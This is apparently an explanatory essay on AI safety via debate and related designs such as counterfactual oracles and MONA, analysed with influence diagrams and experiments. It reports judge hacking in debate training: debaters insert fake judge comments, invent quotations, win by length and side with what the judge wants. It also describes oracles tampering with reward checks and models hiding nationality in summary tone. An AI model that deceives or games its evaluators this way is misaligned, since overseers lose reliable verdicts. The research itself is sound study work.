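This agrees with a general result in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008). They prove that if agents remember enough, any equilibrium found after deleting such useless links is also an equilibrium of the original game. But they warn that deleting links can remove other equilibria, including better ones. In their example, a robot knows which of two restaurants has better food, but only wants to eat where a film star eats. The star wants good food and can see where the robot goes. Both do best if the robot picks the better restaurant and the star follows. Yet the robot's knowledge of the food counts as ignorable, because if the star always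 followed the robot, it would be equally happy at either restaurant.

Debates about the coin can have equilibria of this kind too. If the judge picks winners at random, both debaters can announce how the coin landed without lowering their chances of winning, and anyone who read the transcript would learn it. But the reward gives them no reason to do so, and these equilibria don't make the verdict more informative. Whichever way the coin landed, system 1 can guarantee itself a chance $W(q)$ of winning, and system 2 can prevent it from getting more. So if the rules assign "heads" to one debater and "tails" to the other, the verdict on a fair coin is right exactly half the time at every equilibrium.

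Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* They treat competitive debate as what economists call cheap talk, in which messages don't directly affect the sender's payoff. They show that, for any judge, there is an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information about the answer. In the worst case, even a judge who reasons perfectly about probabilities gains nothing from the debate. They also tested debates about whether an AI-generated answer contained an error. With all three pairs of models in their first experiment, competitive debate did far worse than the stronger model alone. They also found debaters inventing evidence and overstating their confidence.

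Chen and colleagues accept that other researchers have found debates that help judges, and explain these as cases where the debaters reached a more informative equilibrium. In the coin example, with a fixed judge and assigned sides, the verdict is uninformative in every equilibrium. So when a debate helps, either the debaters aren't playing optimally or something other than their words connects the truth to the verdict. In experiments with hidden source texts, for instance, the judge may be able to confirm that a quotation is genuine.

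### A judge who can check evidence

We can represent a judge who has information about the truth from outside the debate by adding an arrow from $T$ to $J$. The judge might open the box, look up a trial record, or already know something about the subject. The path $T \to J \to$ reward avoids all the statements, so nothing a debater has read or said blocks it. $T$ is now requisite even for the last speaker, and the graph admits a response incentive on $T$ at every statement.

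Whether the incentive is present depends on the probabilities. In one example, the opponent's policy is fixed and the judge checks the facts with probability $v$. If the judge checks, the debater wins if and only if its claim is true. Otherwise the judge goes by what sounds plausible, and the debater wins with probability 0.7 if it claims *b* and 0.3 if it claims *a*.

When *b* is true, the debater should always say so. When *a* is true, its chances are

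$$\text{claim } a:\; v + 0.3(1-v) \qquad\qquad \text{claim } b:\; 0.7(1-v)$$

Honesty pays if $v > 0.4(1-v)$, which means $v > 2/7$, or about 29%.

| Probability of a check | Chance of winning with *a* (true) | Chance of winning with *b* (false) | Better claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | *b* |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | *b* |
| 2/7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.42 | *a* |

If $v$ is below 2/7, the debater's only optimal policy is to claim *b* every time, as it would if the judge never checked. The debater therefore has no response incentive, even though the graph admits one and the judge's occasional checks make $J$ depend on $T$, as the arrow between them indicates. If $v$ is above 2/7, the only optimal policy is to tell the truth. The debater has a control incentive on the verdict in both cases.

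More generally, suppose that without a check the false claim's probability of winning exceeds the true claim's by $g$. A debater then does better by being honest if $v > g/(1+g)$. Since $g$ can't exceed 1, checking more than half of all claims is enough to make honesty the better strategy, however biased the judge is, provided the checks are always right. Mistaken checks raise the threshold. If each check in the original example is right only 80% of the time, $v$ has to exceed 0.4 instead of 2/7.

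An opponent can make a check more likely by showing the judge where to look. Suppose the judge checks 20% of claims unaided, but 60% when an opponent points to the relevant page. Suppose also that the opponent does this only when the debater lies. When *a* is true, a debater who claims *a* still wins with probability 0.44, but one who claims *b* now wins with probability only 0.28. The debater therefore has a reason to be honest, even though the judge rarely checks honest claims.

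A response incentive on $T$ doesn't guarantee honesty. For example, if the judge checks claims more than 2/7 of the time against a reference book that always gives the wrong answer, the debater's only optimal policy is to lie every time. That policy responds to $T$ as consistently as the honest one does, and the graph is the same for both.

A debater can also respond to the truth without changing sides. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, describe a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each submits four historical examples. The politician checks all eight, and an economist who submits a false example loses immediately. One economist has 32 genuine examples to choose from and the other has 8, but both can easily find four,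 so the politician can't tell from the examples alone which economist has more.

The politician can still find out who has more examples by asking for something arbitrary, such as examples from countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples is more likely to be able to comply. Under one rule that Heckett and Conitzer analyse, the politician announces a random ranking of all possible submissions and favours whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 different sets of four and the other can form only 70, so this rule picks the better-supported side about 99.8% of the time. Each economist has to respond to the historical facts when choosing examples, but neither argues for the other side. The rule works because the politician checks everything and commits to the ranking in advance.

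### Truths that the question settles

A mathematical question determines its own answer, unlike a question about a coin's position, whose answer depends on the world. If the question is whether 91 is prime, the answer is no, because 91 is 7 times 13. We can draw this as an arrow from $Q$ to $T$, with no separate random input to $T$.

The judge needs no arrow from $T$ here, because the judge reads the question and can multiply 7 by 13. Each question has only one true answer, so the probabilities $P(j \mid q, a)$ can favour it. The prime-counting game works this way.

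The graphical test is misleading if we apply it to $T$ in this case. The only path from $T$ to the reward that avoids the debater's own statement is the fork $T \leftarrow Q \to J$, and the debater's knowledge of $Q$ blocks it. There is therefore no response incentive on $T$, as with a lone adviser describing a hidden coin. But the test would give this result even for a debater that answered every mathematical question correctly, because the debater can work out the answer from the question and ignore $T$. The definition of a response incentive concerns what the debater would do if 91 became prime while remaining 7 times 13, and no judge's verdict depends on that.

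For mathematics, it makes more sense to ask how the debater responds to $Q$. The path $Q \to J \to$ reward is open, so the graph admits a response incentive on the question. An honest debater would answer "not prime" for 91 and "prime" for 97. But a judge who believed all odd numbers were prime would also create a response incentive, since the debater would be rewarded for answering "prime" for 91 and "not prime" for 92. To know whether the debater's answers will be true, we have to know how the judge reasons.

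Some questions contain the answer but are too large for the judge to read. Irving and colleagues give the example of asking whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports a theory about the early universe. The debaters can show the judge small parts of the picture, as the players did with pixels in the digit experiment. Irving and colleagues require that the debaters can't falsify the parts they reveal, so the truth can still affect the verdict even though the debaters choose what the judge sees.

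### The cost of finding arguments

An optimal policy in an influence diagram may be any function of what the agent observes, however hard it is to compute. The diagram is the same whether a debater is asked if 91 is prime or how many primes lie below a 1,000-bit number. Irving and colleagues made a similar simplification by allowing debaters unlimited computing power.

For a real debater, learning the truth may not be worth the effort. In the example with checks, suppose that *a* and *b* are equally likely and $v$ is 0.4. A debater that knows the truth wins 70% of the time, and one that always claims *b* wins 62% of the time. If the effort of finding out the truth reduces the debater's reward by more than 0.08, it should claim *b* without investigating. To show this, the diagram would need a separate decision about whether to investigate, with its own penalty.

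Finding a flaw in an opponent's argument can be much harder than finding a fact, as with obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If Alice's argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate, Bob can give low probabilities, and Alice can't reliably show which probability is wrong.

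Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with computational effort comparable to hers, but some correct arguments also lose. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if she can find an argument that doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. In its protocol, honesty is a *dominant* strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other debater does, for each question rather than on average. Bob may either challenge a subclaim or show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he shows the latter, she loses.

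In the example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one by picking at random, and ten random picks will find one about 95% of the time. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, one false paper would make her wrong, and ten picks might have only a 20% chance of finding it. Instead of searching, Bob can object under the new rules that her argument is too sensitive.

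Subclaims may have subclaims of their own. If Bob has a one-in-$\rho$ chance of picking a false subclaim at each of $d$ levels, he needs on the order of $\rho^d$ attempts to follow a lie down to a subclaim that a person can judge. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, that is about a thousand attempts. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking every branch would take about 9.5 billion checks.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask for human judgments and knows nothing about how people reach them. If every available argument for the true answer is highly sensitive to small errors, a debate may therefore give both sides a reason to respond to the truth and still be impractical to run.

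## Why not remove the incentive, as other designs do?

When a judge is easy to fool, a debater's control incentive on the verdict becomes an incentive to lie. In other AI systems, researchers have removed unwanted control incentives by redesigning what earns the reward. An agent has a control incentive on a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward, so a designer can remove the incentive by cutting an arrow on every such path. This works only if the reward can still be usefully based on something else.

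### Counterfactual oracles

The stock-price predictor had an incentive to influence the world because its prediction affected the company, and what happened to the company determined the predictor's reward. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) defines a prediction as self-fulfilling if it equals what the predictor believes will happen given that it has made that prediction.

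*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a small example in which an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, predicts the profits of fictional companies. If people see the prediction, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a prediction. Predicting 6 raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. Predicting 10.5 raises it to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so the prediction is right. An oracle that maximises its accuracy after people have read its answer should therefore predict 10.5.

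Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that a very capable oracle might also use its answers to persuade people to release it. They proposed the counterfactual oracle as a solution.

1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. A random event, called an erasure, happens with a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. People then read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

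The reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F, o)$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the outcome, and $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, such as $-(F-o)^2$, whose average is highest when the oracle reports what it really expects. Since only erasures count, the best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the outcome to expect if nobody reads the answer. For the company above, this is 6. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way, its error fell to zero in erasures but not when people read its predictions, since reading them still changed the profits.

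Everitt, Ortega and colleagues draw a separate diagram for each case. When people read the answer, the arrows into the reward disappear, because the reward is always 0. When the oracle can earn a reward, the arrow from its answer to the world disappears, because nobody reads the answer. On any one occasion, the oracle either gains nothing from influencing the world or has no way to do so. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later version of the design, in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning.

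The design depends on the automated check, which Armstrong and O'Rourke say the oracle must not be able to manipulate. A reader of the 2019 DeepMind paper objected that this does not fix the incentive, because nobody had explained how to build such a check or be sure it measures the right quantity. The researchers agreed that the argument is valid only under those assumptions.

A critic in the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* thought the design had only moved the problem elsewhere. A superintelligent oracle might do best by giving an answer that tampers with the machine tracking the stock price, and people couldn't notice because they don't look at the answers in erasures. A defender suggested recording the correct answer before anything reads the oracle's output, then computing the reward with something too simple to hack, such as the distance between two numbers.

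### Paying for predicted clicks

The recommender that can gain clicks by influencing its users' opinions has this path to its reward:

posts → user's opinions → clicks

Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose removing the incentive to influence the user's opinions by basing the reward on predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so the diagram no longer has an arrow from the user's changed opinions to the reward.

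Suppose a user clicks on 30% of cycling posts and 10% of political ones, and a week of angry political posts would raise the political rate to 50%. A system rewarded for real clicks may get more of them by spending the week making the user angry. If the system is instead rewarded for predicted clicks, the rate for political posts stays at 10% however angry the user becomes, so it should recommend cycling.

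The prediction has to be about the original user. If developers train the model on clicks from people who have already seen a week of angry posts, the reward will still include the 50% figure. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered that post on its own.

### Approval instead of later rewards

*MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) applies to agents that act over many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn to use early steps to set up a later cheat. A MONA agent maximises only the reward for its current step. An overseer adds an approval score for how useful the action seems likely to be later, which keeps the agent from being short-sighted.

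In the experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that a bad program could pass them. Under MONA, the model got no extra reward for easy tests at the step when it wrote them. The MONA model received less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on separate, more thorough tests.

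Let $a_i$ be the action at step $i$, $s_i$ the state it leads to, $r_i^I$ the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ the approval. By Theorem 3.1, the control incentives behind a MONA agent's choice of $a_i$ stop at the current step. They cover $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ but no later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent also has control incentives on all the later states and rewards. The proof applies the graphical criterion. The action still influences later states, but the arrows from those states no longer lead to anything that the agent is maximising when it acts. (Strictly, the graph only admits the incentives that remain.)

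The incentive on $r_i^A$ remains, and the researchers give the example of an agent that makes a human rater think its action will turn out well. They don't claim that MONA prevents cheating within a single step, and they recommend combining it with methods that help the overseer judge better, a category that includes debate.

The approval also mustn't depend on what happens next. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, and a frozen copy of a model then made the loan decisions. When the approval came from those decisions, it restored a path from later events to the reward, and the first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) has begun to test different ways of constructing approval in a simple simulated world where an agent can block a camera.

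### The two arrows in debate

Each of these designs keeps a source of reward that doesn't pass through the variable it protects. Removing the incentive in debate would mean cutting the path statement → verdict → reward, which would leave the debater with no other source of reward.

| Design | Arrow cut | What can still supply a useful reward |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle, during an erasure | answer → world | the real outcome |
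| Recommender with predicted clicks | changed opinions → reward | a model of the original user |
| MONA | later states → current objective | approval of the current step |
| Debate, first option | statement → verdict | nothing that depends on the statement |
| Debate, second option | verdict → reward | nothing, unless developers can check the answer |

If we cut the arrows from all the statements to the verdict, the judge decides from the question and whatever they already know, like the judge who had made up their mind about the medicine in advance. The verdict then can't train anyone to argue well, because it doesn't depend on what the debaters say. If we let the judge see the answers but not the arguments, the incentive comes back, since a debater could win by choosing an answer that the judge finds plausible, and the opponent couldn't show what is wrong with it.

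If we cut the arrow from the verdict to the reward, the judge can still pick a winner, but winning earns the debaters nothing. A constant reward gives them no reason to argue well. Basing the reward on the correct answer requires someone to know it, and developers who know it don't need a judge to train the system. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* makes this point about its own experiments, which use mathematics questions with known answers only so that the researchers can measure how well training works.

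Alternating between the two cuts, as a counterfactual oracle does, has the same problem. On some occasions the judge would read the debate and give no reward. On the others, something would have to reward the debaters without reading the debate. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues introduce debate for questions where nobody can run such a test in time. The judge also cannot be as simple as the check that the defender of counterfactual oracles proposed. That check measures the distance between two numbers, which leaves little room for persuasion, but a judge has to read arguments that two capable systems wrote to be persuasive.

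A designer could borrow from MONA and score each statement before the opponent replies. This cuts the path through the reply. In the earlier example, a debater chose a dense argument because its opponent rarely rebutted it. Without a rebuttal, the plain argument wins 90% of the time and the dense one 70%, so a debater with an immediate score should choose the plain one. But a plausible lie would also keep its score after the opponent exposed it. The path through the reply gives a debater a reason to confuse its opponent, but it also discourages statements the opponent can refute.

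Developers can remove some arrows around the verdict without harming the debate. For instance, if they use a frozen AI model as the judge, a debater can't change how the judge will assess later debates. The debater still has an incentive to influence the current verdict, and debate can't work without that incentive.

### Competition over real outcomes

Another way to remove a control incentive is to keep the influence diagram's arrows and change its numerical values. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) does this with two competing predictors, so its design looks similar to debate.

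A decision maker wants to choose whichever of two actions is more likely to succeed. The first succeeds 50% of the time and the second 25%. A single predictor estimates both chances, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens after the decision. If it reports both chances honestly, the decision maker picks the first action and the predictor's average score is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The predictor can raise its average score to about −0.56 by reporting that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, because the decision maker then picks the second action, which is worse but has a more predictable result.

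Hudson adds a second predictor and gives each predictor its own score minus the other's. The decision maker uses the more favourable prediction for each action. If one predictor tells the same lie and the other is honest, the decision maker still picks the first action, and the liar scores about 0.22 less than the honest predictor. If both are honest, each has a net score of 0 whichever action the decision maker takes, so neither has a control incentive on the choice, although the path from prediction through action to score is still in the graph.

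Zero-sum competition can make Hudson's predictors indifferent to the decision because they are scored afterwards on the real outcome. Debate is also zero-sum, but the judge's decision is itself the score, so a debater can never be indifferent to it.

### Separating good influence from bad

A designer who can't remove the whole incentive might try to remove only the part that involves manipulation. *Path-specific objectives for safer agent incentives* offers a way to do this once someone has identified the delicate variable, $Z$. The agent's score for an action is the utility it would get if $Z$ behaved as it would have after some default action $\bar a$, written $\mathcal{U}_{Z_{\bar a}}$. In one example, an agent can reach an ice cream before it melts by pushing a person off a path into a river. With the person's position as $Z$, the score assumes that the person is still on the path, so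 pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way round. If we made the verdict $Z$, every statement would get the same score as the default statement, which amounts to cutting the arrow from statement to verdict. We would therefore have to divide the judge's response into parts. Suppose a weak argument convinces the judge 20% of the time, and a convinced judge votes for the debater with probability 0.9. An unconvinced judge does so with probability 0.3 if the style is plain and 0.6 if it is charming. Charm raises the debater's chance of winning from 0.42 to 0.66. A path-specific objective that holds the effect of style at its plain level would give both styles a score of 0.42. But someone must first decide that style is the illegitimate part, and then measure its effect separately from that of the evidence. This is hard when a clear style helps the judge follow a sound argument, or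 when a patient's moving story also reveals a side effect that the trials missed.

An impact measure penalises an agent for moving a variable away from some baseline. This gives the agent a reason to keep the variable there, whereas a path-specific objective makes it indifferent to its effect on the variable. Suppose a medicine works, but the judge starts out only 30% confident that it does. An honest debater who raises this to 90% receives a large penalty, while a dishonest opponent who keeps it at 30% receives none. The penalty therefore gives the opponent an extra reason to stop the judge from learning. To avoid this, the designer would have to exempt changes that come from good evidence, and so would again have to say which influence on the judge is legitimate.

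Researchers have defined manipulation, but a training program cannot easily apply their definitions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which appeals to reasoning and evidence, from manipulation, which deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and people's autonomy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice. A system that could reliably sort a debater's arguments into these two kinds could already do much of the judge's job.

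A designer can change how the verdict depends on the transcript and the facts. Letting the judge look up trial records adds an arrow from the truth to the verdict. Extra rounds let a debater answer a misleading objection. A designer can also restrict what the debaters may say. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this kind of restriction in their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list of safe ones. They warn that two such oracles could collude. If each may send any of 32 safe messages, together they can send 1,024 combinations, and some of those may not be safe. Word limits on critics are a looser restriction of the same kind, but they can also exclude an honest argument that needs more space.

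## Do trained debaters steer the verdict in practice?

Trained debaters do steer verdicts. In one experiment, a critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length, and the accuracy of the answers it criticised fell sharply until the researchers limited how much it could write. But debate has also made some judges, including humans, more accurate.

The influence diagram predicts neither result, because it does not specify $P(j \mid q, a)$, the probability of each verdict given the question and the transcript. Experiments can measure parts of this distribution. Researchers usually choose questions whose answers they know, then count how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

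### Signs of judge hacking

Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes how researchers at Google DeepMind measured it by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both sides of each debate, writing a solution as Alice and criticising it as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer was right. The reward was $r$ for Alice and $1-r$ for Bob, where $r$ is the share of verdicts that favoured Alice.

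For comparison, the researchers trained Alice with the same judge but no critic, and also with an automatic check against the known answer instead of the judge.

The judge itself never changed. If its verdicts became less accurate during training, the cause had to be something in what the model wrote. The researchers tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one who does no better than chance and −1 for one who is always wrong:

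$$\text{MCC} = (a-b)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{s\,(1-s)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $b$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, $p$ is the share of all answers that are right, and $s$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. With hypothetical numbers, judge hacking looks like this:

| Per 100 problems | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
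| Right answers | 70 | 65 |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 9 | 28 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.28 |

Alice's reward rises even though her answers are right less often. If the judge had kept accepting 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, her reward would have fallen to 0.69. The higher reward therefore means Alice has found better ways to persuade the judge, and the lower correlation reflects how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. A lower correlation alone would be weaker evidence, because it can also fall when a model stops making obvious mistakes and leaves only subtle ones for the judge to catch.

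The runs without a critic followed this pattern. Alice's reward kept rising while the correlation fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. Alice learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or by Bob, who took no part in these runs. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, so Alice may have steered the verdict partly by getting the judge to check less.

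Persuasion also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematics did. The gap between rewards on training problems and new ones was much smaller for models trained with the judge than for the model trained on true answers. The researchers suggest that the judge makes similar exploitable errors on all problems, whereas mathematical skills are more problem-specific. A similar problem arises outside debate. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that training a model against its own judgments fails because its verdict on an answer it has been shown doesn't reliably track correctness.

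### Adding a critic

When Bob criticised Alice's solutions, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. Her peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. Debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge instead of true answers.

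The gain of two percentage points is small. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also compared four pooled debate runs, which differed in word limits and instructions, with three runs without a critic and a single run with true answers. They consider the lasting accuracy more important in practice. A developer who doesn't know the answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training then.

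Bob's instructions had little effect on what Bob learned. In most debate runs, the prompt described Bob as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, instead complaining about skipped steps or quibbling over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A prompt telling Bob to present the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour. We would expect this from the influence diagram, because Bob's reward depends on the verdict and not on obeying the prompt.

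The same pressure could also favour the truth. The researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Alice complied at first, and once revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught Alice to ignore the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win. This was a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a habit the model has already learned.

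A further test separated knowing the truth from convincing the judge of it. The researchers fixed Alice's solutions and trained only Bob, this time using the true answers. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too unlikely to change its first assessment.

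Giving the judge two solutions to compare, without a critique, did not reduce hacking either. Alice learned to exploit that judge faster than she learned to exploit a judge who saw only one solution. Comparing solutions evidently isn't enough unless someone points out their flaws.

### A critic that wins by length

The stable results depended on limiting Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

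In a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, members of the team argue that a dishonest Bob may be acceptable because they discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. Bob resembles a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and Alice's answer has to survive the attack. But they report that accuracy collapsed when Bob could write at unlimited length, so this reasoning must have a limit.

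The limit becomes clearer if we look at what Alice gains from being right, which is the difference between the chances of winning with a right answer and with a wrong one. In these hypothetical cases, Bob starts with honest critiques and then learns to attack everything, first with moderate success and then with complete success:

| | Honest critiques | Harsh critiques of everything | Critiques that almost always win |
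|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the judge accepts a right answer | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Alice's gain from being right | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Share of verdicts that are correct, if 80% of answers are right | 84% | 51% | 21% |

Harsh critiques ruin the judge's accuracy, but Alice still does much better with a right answer than with a wrong one, so training can continue to improve Alice's answers. Once Bob wins whether or not Alice's answer is right, Alice has no incentive to answer correctly, and training may favour any answer that looks slightly harder to attack.

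This may explain an apparently contradictory result from Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that accuracy rose while the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques. If so, their experiment resembles the middle column, where the judge is often wrong but still rewards better answers.

The Google DeepMind researchers attribute the difference between the two experiments to task difficulty. Before training, the model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of their easier problems and recognise most mistakes. The Google DeepMind researchers think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. A critic with few real mistakes left to find has more reason to invent some. The Google DeepMind team used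 harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the model's parameters in training. Because these differences occurred together, the comparison can't show which matters most.

The word limit has a cost as well, since a critic who can't explain a subtle error in 150 words leaves that mistake unpunished.

### Weaker judges and extra rounds

The Google DeepMind researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words to see what happens when it can't solve the problems alone. Without a critic, Alice hacked this weakened judge faster than the normal one. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further, bringing accuracy almost to the level of a normal judge that read only a solution and a critique. The rebuttal didn't help the normal judge.

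The transcripts were less encouraging than the quantitative results. Against the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that Alice had misread the problem. In the rebuttals, Alice used capital letters and made accusations. Both were trying to steer the judge, yet the exchange left the judge better informed than Bob's critique alone did. The rebuttal may have helped simply because Alice could deny the invented quotations.

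Rebuttals have less to correct when the critic has not trained against the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested existing models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles without training them to debate. One model proposed a solution, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. Adding rebuttals to the debates made no measurable difference, and the judge reached the same verdict with or without them in 94–99% of cases where debate helped.

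In three of the five debater-judge pairs tested, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong answers. In the other two pairs, debate made no difference.

Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where it didn't help, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. For example, in the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed from one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the model had checked the solution 67–82% of the time after consultancy, but only 16–31% of the time after debate. The arrow from the truth to the verdict, which can give a debater a reason to be honest, may therefore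 weaken when a debater offers the judge an opinion to rely on.

The evidence for these conditions is limited because there were only five pairs. Both held in the same three pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't separate them. The benefit also depended on the judge's instructions. In one pair, a simpler prompt cut the benefit from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

### Does the critic need training?

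A team at Arcadia Alignment reached a different conclusion from Google DeepMind about whether the critic has to learn. They generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if a debater could choose the best of several. This "best-of-N" method, which they used instead of training models, imitates training because it favours whatever the judge prefers. It also resembles the earlier calculation in which a debater searched hundreds of misleading statements for one that worked.

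On programming problems, when the proposer submitted whichever of up to 20 solutions the judge liked best, its win rate rose and its accuracy fell. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy. Letting the critic also choose its most damaging critique made no measurable difference, so an ordinary critic seemed to provide nearly all of the benefit.

In the Google DeepMind experiments, by contrast, preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with no critic, so the researchers concluded that Bob had to learn alongside Alice. The results may differ because best-of-N can choose only from statements that the model already tends to produce, while reinforcement learning can gradually discover statements that the model would almost never have produced, including ones that defeat a fixed critic. The Arcadia team agrees that stronger optimisation might reveal a benefit from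 training the critic. Their main results came from 28 questions, and their judge had to give its verdict without reasoning first.

### Choosing what the judge wants to hear

In these experiments, the proposer chose its own answer, so it could influence the verdict before making any argument. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, examined this choice using 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked four models for their views several times in different wordings, kept only the questions that each model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the model's beliefs. Then they described a judge who was likely to disagree and asked the model which side it wanted to defend.

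The models often switched to the side that the judge seemed likely to favour. Without a description of the judge, they rarely abandoned their earlier answers. None of them had been trained to win debates, so a tendency to say what the judge wants to hear can exist before debate training.

The debaters nevertheless won more often when they argued for what they had originally said they believed. The researchers see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the support is limited because these questions have no known answers and a sincere debater can be wrong. Another AI model that compared individual arguments tended to rate the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. The judge in the debates was also an AI model, and the researchers had told it to be objective instead of playing the person they had described, so the experiment can't show whether switching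 sides would have helped the debaters win with a judge who really held those views.

### Human judges and rhetoric

The way a debater argues can also sway human judges. In the experiment reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read one AI-generated debate about a detective story, whose culprit the researchers knew, and chose which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments using one of four techniques: presenting a favourable idea early to influence later judgments, reasoning fallaciously, using jargon, or adding length. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

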